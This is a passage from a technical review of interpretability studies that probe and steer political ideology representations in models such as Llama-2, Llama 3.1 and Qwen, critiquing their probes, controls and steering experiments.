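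The political prompt raises the scores by 0.083 in Llama-2, 0.199 in Llama-3.1 and 0.141 in Qwen. Nourji suggests that political framing adds something beyond recognition of the name, but the two prompts also differ in other ways. The political prompt contains the name twice and ends shortly after the second mention, whereas the reversal prompt contains it once, followed by further instructions. The reversal prompt also requires the model to start spelling the name backwards, which may leave less information about the person at the final token. A better comparison would keep the wording and change only the subject, for example by asking for a recipe by the lawmaker and beginning the answer with "In 2019, [NAME] said that".

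The control cannot separate knowledge of a person from hints in the name, since both prompts contain the same names. These hints could be useful. In the Congress after the one Kim and colleagues studied, Pew Research Center counted 50 Democratic and 91 Republican representatives from the South. Of these, 31 Democrats and 5 Republicans were Black or Hispanic. Guessing that these 36 were Democrats and the rest were Republicans would be right for 117 of the 141, or 83%.

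A name reveals ethnicity only some of the time, so names alone would predict party less well than ethnicity does. A researcher could measure how much names contribute by running the trained probes on invented names, with first names and surnames similar to those of lawmakers. The model has no facts about invented people, so any difference in the probes' output between typically Democratic and typically Republican names would have to come from the names. Nourji suggests a related check with the names of non-politicians.

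### Do shared head rankings show shared politics?

Nourji also compared the head maps with each other. Spearman's ρ between two maps measures whether the same heads rank relatively high in both.

The comparison uses only the order of the scores, not their size. Suppose four heads score 0.85, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20 on Congress, and 0.41, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10 on the European Parliament. The heads are in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, even though each score is about half as high on the European Parliament.

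| Comparison of head rankings | Correlation across the three models |
|---|---|
| 116th Congress and each earlier Congress | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| 116th Congress and European Parliament | 0.85 to 0.92 |
| Either legislature and the name-reversal control | 0.48 to 0.62 |
| Rankings with randomly shuffled scores | below 0.25 |

Testing some of the same people twice does not fully explain the close match between Congresses. Manning reports that representatives in the 116th Congress had served 8.6 years on average when it began, so most probably arrived after the 108th Congress ended in 2005. The match with the European Parliament involves entirely different people and votes. Nourji concludes that the models have a partly shared structure for political ideology that also depends on the politicians' identities.

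Another possible explanation is that some heads copy facts about a named person to the end of the sentence, whatever the facts are. This would not require any shared structure for politics. The prompts for the two legislatures are almost identical, since both ask for a statement by a named politician and end with the name and "said that". The same heads would then copy information about the person to the last token in each case, and they would rank highly for any label that this information helps to predict, including age or home state.

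On this explanation, the weaker match with the name-reversal control could come from its wording, since that control has the same people and labels as the 116th Congress but a different prompt. Rankings from the European test, which has different people and labels but nearly the same prompt, match those for Congress much better. The results suggest that the prompt has a large effect on which heads score well, but they don't show whether its political content or its sentence structure is responsible.

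Nourji also ranked the heads by sign accuracy, the share of politicians whom a probe places on the correct side of zero, and found a similar pattern. In Congress, a politician's side of zero is nearly the same as their party, so the rankings for different Congresses could be similar even if the heads encoded only party.

The shuffled scores do not help decide between the explanations. They show that two maps do not match when there is nothing to predict, but heads that carry general facts about people would produce matching maps for any real label. Some agreement is also likely because the high scores in all the maps are concentrated in certain layers, and little information about a full name has been combined by the earliest layers. Comparing all 1,024 heads therefore increases the measured agreement between two maps because early heads score badly in both. A stricter comparison would rank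 only the heads within the same layer, or only those that score well in at least one map.

The most useful control would keep Nourji's prompt and lawmakers but replace the ideology scores with birth years. Ages vary enough for this, since Manning lists members from 29 to 85 at the start of the 116th Congress. If the birth-year map matched the ideology map at about 0.9, the shared ranking would show heads that carry facts about named people. If it matched at only about 0.5 even though the probes predicted birth years well, that would be good evidence that some heads specialise in politics. Running the name-reversal task on European politicians would similarly test the role of the prompt. If the two reversal maps matched at about 0.9, the shared wording would be enough to explain the result.

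Even if the rankings matched perfectly, the probes might not be detecting the same thing in each head. One direction in a head could separate American politicians while another separates European ones. Nourji trained separate probes for each legislature and compared their scores, not their coefficients. Applying the probes for Congress to the European politicians without retraining would test for a common direction.

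### A party direction or a broader axis

Kim and colleagues applied the lawmaker probes to news outlets and found correlations of 0.720 to 0.798. This is the best evidence from these probes for a political direction that extends beyond lawmakers' names.

The outlet result is weaker evidence that this direction measures degrees of ideology. The 0.866 baseline applies to any ranking split into two equal halves, so a predictor that only sorted the outlets into left and right halves would beat all three models. That rough split could come from associations between outlets and parties. Kim and colleagues do not report whether the probes can distinguish moderately conservative outlets from strongly conservative ones, the equivalent of a within-party test.

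An ideological axis could also combine several different opinions. These are hard to separate using American lawmakers, because their positions on most issues are correlated. Pew Research Center cites Keith Poole, one of the creators of NOMINATE, who wrote in 2017 that almost every vote in Congress now follows liberal–conservative lines. A direction for support of free markets, one for religious tradition and one for the Republican Party would therefore all rank these lawmakers in nearly the same order.

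Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used written statements instead of lawmakers and split the left–right scale into four axes in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. Their example is France's National Front, which people usually describe as far right although it supports some left-wing economic policies, a combination that a single left–right label would hide.

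| Axis | Left | Right | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, banking |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Free speech, voting rights |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education |

The researchers took the concepts from 8values, an online political quiz, and collected 970 headlines from AllSides, a website that compares news coverage from the left and right. For each headline, they asked GPT-4o to write statements supporting the left or right concept on the relevant axis. They ran the roughly 10,000 resulting statements through eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, recorded the activations at the last token in every layer, and looked for a direction for each concept.

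Hu and colleagues compared the directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the directions for economic equality, a left-wing concept, and authority, a right-wing one, had a similarity of 0.85. By layer 28, it had dropped to −0.17. They conclude that the model mixes some left and right concepts in its early layers and separates them later.

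The method behind these two figures calls for some caution because it may not isolate political content. It takes the difference between the activations for each left statement and its right counterpart, then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. That direction could reflect the statements' length or style instead, particularly in early layers, where the left and right statements still largely overlap. In Gemma-1B, the method's best accuracy was 50% to 51% on all four axes, no better than guessing. In Llama3-8B, it reached 79% to 94%, but at the best layer rather than layer 8.

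Linear probes were more reliable. In Llama3-8B, the best layer's probe distinguished left from right statements with 98.7% accuracy on the economic axis, 99.1% on the diplomatic, 91.6% on the civil and 96.5% on the society axis. Some of this accuracy may come from vocabulary, since GPT-4o wrote the statements from lists of terms such as "flat tax" and "border control". A probe trained on a single left–right axis also did well on statements from the same source.

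Hu and colleagues tested the probes on new statements from the 8values quiz and an AllSides exercise on media bias. The single-axis probe became less accurate, while the four specialised probes remained accurate. This suggests that a single left–right direction misses distinctions that the model's activations contain. However, the 8values quiz had also supplied the definitions of the four axes, which may have favoured the specialised probes.

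A more revealing test of the lawmaker probes would use opinions that cross the usual party lines. A statement that supports both free markets and strong civil liberties is right-wing on one of these axes and left-wing on another. Hu and colleagues found that activations for these two concepts overlap in layer 20 of Llama3-8B. If a lawmaker probe scored statements as conservative whenever they favoured free markets, whatever their position on civil liberties, it would be tracking economic views more than a general ideology. Hu and colleagues probed whole layers, so it is still unknown whether separate heads represent the four axes or whether the heads that best predict lawmakers' scores combine them.

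## Whole layers instead of heads: partisan tweets in Llama 3.1

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, probed whole layers instead of single heads, and used politicians' writing instead of their names. The data are 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023, each labeled with its author's party. The model is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which, like Llama-2-7B, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

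The evidence is in the tweet itself, so the model doesn't need to know anything about the author. Some tweets make the task very easy, since Republicans often mention accounts such as @HouseGOP, which include their party's nickname. Others, such as a bare link or a birthday greeting, contain almost no evidence. Jacobvs published the dataset, *PoliticalTweets*, with a licence but no description of how the tweets were chosen.

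### The score at each layer

Tam ran each tweet through the model and recorded the residual stream at the last token in every layer. Tam then trained a logistic regression for each layer, a linear probe that outputs the probability that the tweet's author belongs to a given party. The scores come from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the tweets into five parts instead of two.

| Layer, numbered from 0 | AUC |
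|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.53 to 0.70 |
| 5 to 13 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 14 | above 0.92 |
| 18 | 0.935 |
| Last | about 0.945 |

Tam takes the low early scores as a sign that these layers capture little beyond surface wording. The scores may also be low because the probe reads the last token of each tweet, which is often a full stop or a piece of a web link. In the first few layers, the attention heads have had little chance to bring information there from the rest of the tweet. A probe in layer 1 might easily detect "GOP" at its own token and still miss it at the last one. The curve shows when information about party reaches the last token, which may be later than when the model first computes it.

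The curve has a similar shape for topics other than politics. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that the accuracy of linear probes rises quickly in the first half of a model and only slightly in the second.

When Tam simply asked the model for the author's party, it was right for 64.4% of the tweets. Tam explains the gap partly by tweets that contain no clue, which reduce accuracy more than AUC. Suppose a third of each party's tweets contain no clue, and the probe gives them all the same middle score but separates the rest perfectly. Among pairs with one tweet from each party, the probe then fails to rank only those in which neither tweet contains a clue. These are a ninth of the pairs and count as half right, so the AUC is 0.94. With equal numbers of tweets from each party, the accuracy would be 83%, because the probe has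 to guess for a third of the tweets.

That still leaves a gap of almost 20 percentage points. Tam concludes that the model encodes more about party than its answers show. But the probe learned from about 152,000 labelled tweets, whereas the model answered without that training, so some of the probe's advantage could come from learning what is typical of this dataset.

Tam chose layer 18 for the later experiments even though the last layer has a higher AUC. No later layers process a change made in the last layer before the model predicts the next token. At layer 14, the representation has only just become stable. Layer 18 is a compromise, with a clear party signal and over a dozen layers after it. Tam does not compare steering at different layers, so it is unknown whether layer 18 is the best place to intervene.

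### What layer scores and head scores measure

The score for layer 18 shows that a probe can read out party by that point, but not which component supplied the information. The source could be a head in layer 12, several heads together or a feed-forward network, which a head map leaves out.

A head map narrows the search to single components, although a high-scoring head may only be passing on information from an earlier layer. Later layers may still add information about party where Tam's curve is flat. If the residual stream already contains that information, adding it again would produce high-scoring heads without raising the layer's score.

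Llama-2's best heads for lawmakers' names are mostly in layers 14 to 18, close to where Tam's curve levels off. This would make sense if heads in the middle layers bring political information to the last token and the residual stream then keeps it. But the two results come from different models and inputs, so the match may be a coincidence. A direct test would probe every head and layer of one model on the same tweets.

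The two types of probe also need different amounts of data. The table shows how many training examples there are for each weight.

| Training data | Head probe, 128 weights | Layer probe, 4,096 weights |
|---|---|---|
| 276 lawmakers (half of 552) | 2.2 | 0.07 |
| About 152,000 tweets (four fifths of 190,491) | 1,191 | 37 |

A linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. With 276 lawmakers, a layer probe would have almost 15 weights per person, and its predictions for new lawmakers would depend heavily on the penalty for large weights. The 190,491 tweets outnumber a layer probe's weights, but they are not independent examples of party, because each author wrote many of them and belongs to one party. If the dataset covers most of Congress, it has several hundred authors, far fewer than the probe has weights.

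Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared heads and layers directly, although with a different measure. The study covers 169 groups of Americans who share two characteristics, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair of groups, Robbani calculated how much their answers to Pew surveys differed, then described the groups to Mistral-7B and measured how far apart the activations were. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances, so a high score means groups with similar opinions also have similar activations.

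The best of 1,024 heads has more chances to score well by luck than the best of 33 positions in the residual stream, so Robbani chose the best location on one part of the data and scored it on another. As a further control, Robbani included 1,024 random projections that each reduce the residual stream to 128 numbers, the size of a head activation.

| Characteristics | Heads | Residual stream | Random projections |
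|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Religion and party | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Race and party | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Race and ideology | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Education and income | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Race and religion | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The heads do clearly better in every row except education and income. The random projections score about the same as the full stream, so the heads' advantage does not come from their smaller size. Robbani suggests that a few heads carry the signal and that adding up all the components dilutes it.

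A trained probe may not show the same advantage for heads over layers. Robbani's distances use the activations as they are, so unrelated content in the residual stream can obscure the differences between groups. A trained probe can give that content little weight and, with enough data, may recover most of what a single head added to the stream.

### Tweets by the same author

Tam doesn't mention keeping each author's tweets together in cross-validation. If the tweets were assigned to the five parts at random, nearly every author would have tweets in both the training and the test data. Even for an author with only ten tweets, the chance that all ten land in the same part is about one in two million.

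The probe could then score well by recognising authors. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican from Wisconsin, signs some of his tweets "DVO". A probe that links this signature to Republicans will classify his other signed tweets correctly, but the link won't help it classify tweets by a new author. Home states, local events and favourite hashtags can also identify authors in this way.

Single tweets reveal a lot about who wrote them. In Bytepawn's *Predicting party affiliation of US politicians using fasttext*, a simple text classifier identified the right politician for 22.9% of test tweets, about 200 times the rate for random guessing. When links and mentions of other accounts were removed from the tweets, the figure was 18.4%. The same type of classifier predicted party with only about 75% accuracy.

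The AUC of 0.935 may therefore overstate performance on tweets by new authors, but the published results don't show by how much. The overlap may also be smaller than it seems. Some sections of the dataset list one member's tweets in consecutive rows, so a split without shuffling would keep many authors' tweets in the same part. Tam could settle this by repeating the analysis with each author's tweets in only one of the five parts.

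At layer 18, the probe scores 0.935 in cross-validation and 0.945 on all tweets. This small difference suggests that it hardly memorised individual tweets, but doesn't rule out that it memorised authors, which would make both scores too high.

### One direction or several?

The simplest way to find a party direction is to subtract the average activation for Democratic tweets from the average for Republican ones. At layer 18, this mean-difference direction has an AUC of only 0.715. Tam takes the gap between this score and the trained probe's as a sign that the model represents party in several dimensions.

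The trained probe also uses a single direction, since its 4,096 weights give one score per tweet. One direction is therefore enough for a high AUC, but the mean difference is not the best one.

Correlations between activations could explain why. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first averages 2 points higher for Republican tweets, but it also rises when a tweet is about the economy, regardless of party. The second also rises for tweets about the economy but has the same average in both parties, so the mean-difference direction uses only the first. If the first number follows a bell curve within each party, with a standard deviation of 2.5, the AUC is 0.71.

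A trained probe can do better by subtracting most of the second number from the first, which largely cancels the effect of the topic. If the second number has the same standard deviation and the two correlate at 0.93 within each party, the AUC rises to 0.94. In general, when both parties' activations have the same bell-shaped spread, the best direction is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_R - \mu_D)$$

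where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_D$ are the two average activations and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the parties, which describes how the numbers vary together. In the example, $w$ is proportional to (1, −0.93).

The example produces almost the same gap as Tam found, although party affects only one of the two numbers, so the gap alone is not evidence of several dimensions. Tam does not report a score for the corrected direction. A better test for further dimensions would be to remove the trained direction from the activations and train a new probe on what is left. If the new probe still predicted party well, the information about party would not be limited to one direction.

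The example also shows why a direction that is good for reading may be less suitable for steering. Adding (1, −0.93) to an activation raises the party number but lowers the topic number almost as much, so steering along a trained direction can change things unrelated to party. Tam steered only with the trained direction, so we don't know whether the mean difference would have worked better.

Tam also broke down the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. It had 32,768 features, and at most 64 could be active for any tweet. At layer 18, a probe on the features reached an AUC of 0.911, slightly below the 0.935 for a probe on the full activations. By the last layer, both probes scored about 0.94.

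Five of the ten features with the largest weights each responded almost only to one party's tweets. The 30 tweets that most strongly activated one feature were all Democratic and dealt with voting rights and democracy. Another feature responded to Republican attacks on the Biden administration. Part of the direction may therefore reflect opposition to the sitting president, which would come from the other party if the presidency changed parties. Training a probe on tweets from the Biden years and testing it on tweets from Trump's first term would show how much this matters.

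### Steering and ablation on 150 prompts

To test whether the direction affects what the model writes, Tam changed the activations at layer 18 while the model completed 150 prompts, mostly on disputed political issues. With $h$ for the activation and $\hat\omega$ for the party direction, scaled to length 1, the two interventions are

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + f\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat\omega \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h\cdot\hat\omega)\,\hat\omega$$

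Steering pushes the activation to the right if $f$ is positive and to the left if it is negative. Tam used pushes of 15% to 30% of the activation's length. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. The table summarises Tam's five political examples.

| Prompt | Ablated | Steered left | Steered right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | Against it | For it | Against it, quoting Republican Mo Brooks |
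| Raising the minimum wage to $15 would | Mixed | For it, citing the Economic Policy Institute | Against it, citing the Cato Institute |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Against repeal | Against repeal, quoting Democrat Harry Reid | Against repeal, citing medical groups |
| Packing the Supreme Court would be | Against it, with a columnist's byline | Against it, quoting Barack Obama | A "power grab by Trump" |
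| Bernie Sanders represents | Neutral facts | Praise for a "champion of the working class" | The "radical left", though moderate for Vermont |

Steering worked as expected for Medicare for All and the minimum wage. It did not reverse the model's position on Obamacare, where all three versions oppose repeal. Tam describes this as a change of style, because the model supports the same position with different sources. On the Supreme Court, steering the model left produced an argument against a proposal that mainly Democrats support.

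Ablation did not reliably make the text neutral. The ablated model still produced a conservative argument against Medicare for All and a liberal one against repealing Obamacare. Tam says the Supreme Court completion also kept a left-leaning framing, although it calls court packing a "disaster for American democracy", which is closer to the Republican position. Tam suggests that the model may have a general lean, that the probe may have missed other party directions, and that later layers may restore the signal.

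Steering also affected answers to some prompts without an obvious political subject. When asked about the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Its answers about cars and home energy showed no clear political change.

The model often invented quotations. It attributed them to real people, usually on the appropriate side, but Tam could not find the statements. The Mo Brooks quotation, which includes a made-up tax increase of "20–30%", appeared at the weakest steering strength. But the invented byline on the Supreme Court appeared under ablation, when the party direction was absent at layer 18, so some of the inventions may come from the model's tendency to continue a prompt like a news article.

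The results are hard to interpret because Tam shows no completions from the unchanged model, does not count how many of the 150 prompts moved in the expected direction, and does not include a control that pushes the activations equally far in a random direction. Such a control would show how much of the change comes from the disturbance alone. Still, the clear contrast between left and right on several prompts is good evidence that the direction can influence political content.

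These experiments are weaker evidence for Tam's broader claim that the model infers a user's party and adapts its answers to match. They changed the activations directly, and the probe learned from politicians' tweets rather than conversations with users. Testing the claim would require conversations that reveal users' politics, after which each user asks the model the same question.

### The party direction before and after alignment training

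*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model has had only the initial training on large amounts of text, while Meta trained the Instruct model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Tam gave both models 84 prompts about politics, history, science and everyday subjects, and calculated each prompt's score along the party direction at layer 18. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

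| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |

The base model often wrote from a partisan point of view. Given the prompt "The ACLU fights for", which had the lowest score, it wrote as if it were the civil liberties group. The prompt with the highest score was about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the model again wrote as if it were the organisation. The Instruct model described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the party direction in place but disconnects it from the text the model writes.

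A major limitation is that Tam trained the direction only on the Instruct model's activations. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores therefore should not be read as partisan positions, and that such a reading would require a probe trained on the base model. For example, the base model's Heritage Foundation score of 1.253 is about 12 standard deviations above the Instruct model's average for Republican tweets (0.080, with a standard deviation of 0.097). The prompt is unlikely to be that much more Republican than a typical Republican tweet. The base model's activations may vary more along this direction for other reasons.

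The zero point is uncertain even for the Instruct model. Its average score of 0.169 is further right than that of the average Republican tweet, yet its answers are balanced. Tam attributes 0.114 of that score to a constant in the sparse autoencoder that reflects the average position of the tweets. But Democratic tweets average −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080, so the average of all tweets can't be as high as 0.114. The scores for tweets and prompts may therefore have different zero points. If so, ablation, which sets the score to zero, may push the model to one side instead of making it neutral.

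The prompt format could explain part of the difference between the models. Chat models normally receive a user's message inside a template that marks where the answer should begin. Tam does not say whether the Instruct model received one, but its answers suggest it did. Given "Medicare for All would", it started a new sentence explaining the proposal, whereas the base model continued the unfinished one. If Tam recorded the activations at the end of a template, the last token would be the same for every prompt, which could make the scores more alike. Running both models on the same plain text would remove the difference in format.

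Tam also compared the five political features from the sparse autoencoder in the base and Instruct models. Some were active in the base model for a few prompts, including one that responded to abortion but also to healthy breakfasts and buying a car. In the Instruct model, all five were at exactly zero for all 84 prompts. A political feature could still be weakly present there, because the autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

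In a final experiment, Tam steered both models with single features on 12 prompts. The base model's output described federal diversity programmes as "a joke" with the anti-Biden feature and as a "moral imperative" with a progressive feature. The Instruct model produced a neutral description both times. The party scores shifted by the same amount in both models, but adding the same vector always changes the score equally, so this does not show that the two models represent party in the same way.

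The Instruct model's resistance is surprising because steering the same model along the full party direction had produced strongly partisan text. Single features may be too weak or too narrow to have that effect. The prompt format may also have differed, since the Instruct model in the earlier experiment continued unfinished sentences, as the base model does. Tam also included the full direction in the later experiment, but reports only how far it moved the scores and gives no examples of the text. Steering the Instruct model along the full direction with and without the chat template would show whether alignment training or the template blocks its influence.

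## Steering the heads that probes select

A probe's coefficients also define a direction for steering. Tam pushed the residual stream of a whole layer along such a direction. Kim and colleagues instead steered individual heads, using the probes they had trained on lawmakers' names. Two later projects adapted their method. If pushing the activations to the conservative side makes the text more conservative, the direction can influence what the model writes.

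### Shifting a head during generation

The method comes from Li and colleagues, who used it to make answers more truthful. Kim and colleagues ranked all heads by probe score and selected the best $K$. In each selected head, they replaced the activation $x$ with

$$x^{(\alpha)}_{\ell,h} = x_{\ell,h} + \alpha\,\hat\sigma_{\ell,h}\,\hat\theta_{\ell,h}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the probe's coefficient vector, and $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated standard deviation of the head's activations, which scales the push to the head's normal range. The researcher chooses one $\alpha$ for all heads. A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards the conservative side and a negative one towards the liberal side.

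Suppose a user asks Llama-2 for a statement about immigration, and the answer so far is "Regarding immigration, I believe that". To generate the next token, the model processes the word "that" layer by layer. In layer 15, head 18 collects information from earlier tokens and produces 128 numbers. The researcher's code adds the shift to these numbers, the output matrix maps the result back to 4,096 dimensions, and the layer adds it to the residual stream. All later layers work with the changed stream, and any selected heads in those layers receive their own shifts. The model generates a token, such as "we", and the code repeats the procedure for that token.

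In the Max Rose example, which uses made-up numbers, the activation was (0.5, −1.0, 0.2), the coefficients were (0.1, 0.2, −0.3) and the probe's prediction was −0.21. With $\alpha = 20$ and $\hat\sigma = 0.1$, the shift is twice the coefficients, or (0.2, 0.4, −0.6). The new activation is (0.7, −0.6, −0.4), and the prediction rises to 0.07. In general, steering changes the prediction by $\alpha\hat\sigma\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2$. Because this always moves the prediction in the intended direction, whether the steering has worked can be judged only from the generated text.

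The shift is the same at every token, whatever the head has computed. Li and colleagues point out that steering several heads in one layer is therefore equivalent to adding a single fixed vector to the residual stream:

$$v_\ell = \alpha \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{selected}} Q_{\ell,h}\,\hat\sigma_{\ell,h}\,\hat\theta_{\ell,h}$$

A researcher could add this vector without modifying any head and get the same text. Successful steering therefore shows that the rest of the model responds to the vector, but not that the selected heads normally supply it. To test that, a researcher would have to remove the heads' own output (ablation) and check whether the political content changes. None of the head-steering experiments in this section included ablation.

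Values of $\alpha$ are hard to compare between studies. Li and colleagues measured the standard deviation along the direction, so their $\alpha$ is a number of standard deviations. Kim and colleagues describe their direction only as the fitted coefficients, a vector whose length may differ between heads.

### Steering 1,134 essays

Kim and colleagues asked Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna for essays on the same nine issues they had used without steering, including abortion, gun control, climate change and free speech. They steered 16, 32, 48, 64, 80 or 96 heads, with seven values of $\alpha$ from −30 to 30. One essay for each combination of model, issue, number of heads and $\alpha$ gives 3 × 9 × 6 × 7 = 1,134 essays.

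GPT-4o rated the political slant of each essay on a seven-point scale. As a check, three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans rated 21 of Llama-2's essays. GPT-4o's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.952 with the average human ratings. The intraclass correlation, which also falls if one rater gives consistently higher scores than the other, was 0.91. The agreement was close, but the sample was small and included no essays by Mistral or Vicuna.

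Kim and colleagues describe the rating scale inconsistently. In the instructions to GPT-4o, 1 means strongly conservative and 7 strongly liberal. In a diagram of the method and the description of a follow-up experiment, 1 is the liberal end. As $\alpha$ increases, the ratings rise and the example essays become more conservative, so the reported results make sense only if high ratings mean conservative. The researchers probably reversed GPT-4o's ratings before analysing them.

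For essays with 64, 80 or 96 steered heads, the correlation between $\alpha$ and conservative slant was 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering fewer heads had less effect. The correlation was positive for all nine issues, highest for immigration and abortion and lower for issues such as free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion, so the slant of the model's essays can shift further on those issues.

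Steering clearly changed some of the essays. With $\alpha = -20$, Llama-2 wrote about "systemic injustices" in the immigration system. With $\alpha = 20$, it generated an essay in favor of merit-based immigration and against "socialism or globalism". Its statement on same-sex marriage at $\alpha = 20$ was contradictory, with support for people's right to marry someone of any gender followed by the position that marriage should be between a man and a woman. Steering seems to have added a conservative position here without removing the model's usual one.

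The model and number of heads that worked best for prediction did not work best for steering. Vicuna's probes predicted lawmakers' scores best, but Vicuna responded least to steering. In Llama-2, averaging the predictions of 32 heads worked better than averaging 96, while steering was more effective with more heads. However, steering 96 heads at $\alpha = 20$ is also a stronger total intervention than steering 32, so it is unclear whether the extra heads matter or only the larger intervention.

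Stronger steering damages the text. Kim and colleagues tested values of $\alpha$ from −50 to 50 and asked GPT-4o whether the essays were coherent and comprehensive. When $\alpha$ was below −30 or above 30, fewer than 40% of each model's essays passed. At −50, one Mistral essay about abortion kept repeating the phrase "are not able to work".

Kim and colleagues also tested whether steering works for events that came after Llama-2's pre-training data. They gave the model neutral facts about the ADVANCE Act, a US law on nuclear energy, and the 2023 United Auto Workers strike, and had it write 21 essays on each. The correlations between $\alpha$ and slant were 0.479 and 0.470. The model supported the nuclear law whichever way it was steered, but it wrote about the climate and marginalised communities when steered left and about dependence on Russia and China when steered right. It can't have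 copied these arguments from coverage of the law, though it could have drawn on older debates about nuclear power.

### Early and late layers

Many of the heads with good probe scores are in the later layers. Kim and colleagues therefore compared steering in layers 1 to 21 with steering in layers 22 to 32. The correlation between $\alpha$ and slant was 0.540 for the earlier layers and −0.022 for the later ones. The paper's text attributes the result to Llama-2, but the figure's caption names all three models.

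The essays on same-sex marriage differ in the same way. At $\alpha = 20$, steering the earlier layers produced a statement opposing same-sex marriage on religious grounds. Steering the later layers at the same value produced a statement that people should have the right to marry the person they love, much like the one at $\alpha = -20$.

If the researchers generated one Llama-2 essay for each issue and value of $\alpha$, each correlation is based on 63 essays, and the 95% confidence interval for the later layers runs from about −0.27 to 0.23. Steering the later layers could still have a weak effect, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between −0.022 and 0.540.

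A good probe score does not make a head useful for steering. The study's clearest evidence comes from Llama-2, where head 5 in layer 26 predicts lawmakers' scores at 0.840, only 0.014 below the best head, but lies in the late layers where steering had no measurable effect. Half of Vicuna's ten best heads, including the top two, are also in these late layers, compared with two of Mistral's and one of Llama-2's. If late steering also fails in Vicuna, this could help explain why the model responded weakly to steering.

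One possible explanation is that fewer layers remain to act on the change. As Tam noted, no further layers process a change made in the last layer. But a change in layer 22 still passes through ten more layers, so this explanation works only if the model has largely determined the content of its next words by then. Late heads could still carry information about ideology, but the remaining layers might make little use of it.

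Research on other topics gives some support for this. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that steering usually worked best before the layer where probes were most accurate, while the model could still change the information. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a probe at layer 24 of Llama-3-8B could still predict whether the model would agree with a statement, with an AUC of 0.72, but steering at that layer had a negligible effect. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025), which studied political bias, found the strongest ideological signals in the middle layers and reported that very late layers mainly affect fluency.

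However, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found some concepts for which steering worked only in late layers, including layer 22 of a Gemma model. The result for political slant may therefore depend on the concept, the model or the directions that Kim and colleagues used.

Another explanation is that the two sets of heads were unequal. The earlier region has 21 layers and 672 heads, and the later one has 11 layers and 352 heads. Kim and colleagues used $K = 96$, but do not say whether they chose 96 heads in each region or divided the 96 best overall between them. If they divided the 96, the later region probably had far fewer steered heads and was steered less strongly. Even with 96 in each, the heads in the earlier region could be spread over almost twice as many layers.

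The number of layers steered could matter because later layers may undo a change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering a single layer faded within a few layers, while steering a range of layers affected the model's output. The residual stream also usually grows as each layer adds to it, so a steering vector of the same size changes its direction less in a late layer.

A fairer comparison would steer equal numbers of heads in, for example, layers 12 to 21 and layers 22 to 31, and scale the added vectors to be equally large relative to the residual stream. If only the earlier layers then affected the text, unequal numbers of heads could not explain the difference.

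### Random heads and directions

Kim and colleagues do not report steering random heads or random directions. Still, their results rule out the possibility that any disturbance changes the slant in the same way, because positive and negative values of $\alpha$ moved the essays in opposite directions. The combined push must therefore have some political content.

It is less clear whether selecting heads by probe score matters. In Llama-2, averaging the predictions of the best 512 heads, half of the model's heads, still gave a correlation of 0.848 with lawmakers' scores, so hundreds of heads may have a usable direction. Steering 96 random heads from the middle layers, each along its own probe direction, might work as well as steering the top 96. If so, the probes would have found useful directions but no special set of heads.

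Steering the selected heads equally strongly in random directions would show how much the ratings move when the direction has no meaning. Li and colleagues included this control in their work on truthfulness in LLaMA-7B. The table shows their combined score for truthful and informative answers at the best $\alpha$ for each direction.

| Direction | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
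| Probe coefficients | 34.8% |
| Difference between average activations | 42.3% |

Steering with the probe coefficients worked better than steering in a random direction, but achieved only about a third of the gain from using the difference between the averages. Kim and colleagues used the coefficients, so their results may understate how far these heads can shift political slant. More recent head-steering experiments include stricter controls. For example, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) used random directions of the same length and shuffled the real directions among the selected heads.

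### Bias detection, voting and neutral rewriting

In a November 2025 paper that became the basis for the 2026 thesis, Zhang tested whether the lawmaker directions affect tasks other than writing political statements. Zhang trained new probes for each of three models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and steered the heads whose probes had the highest R².

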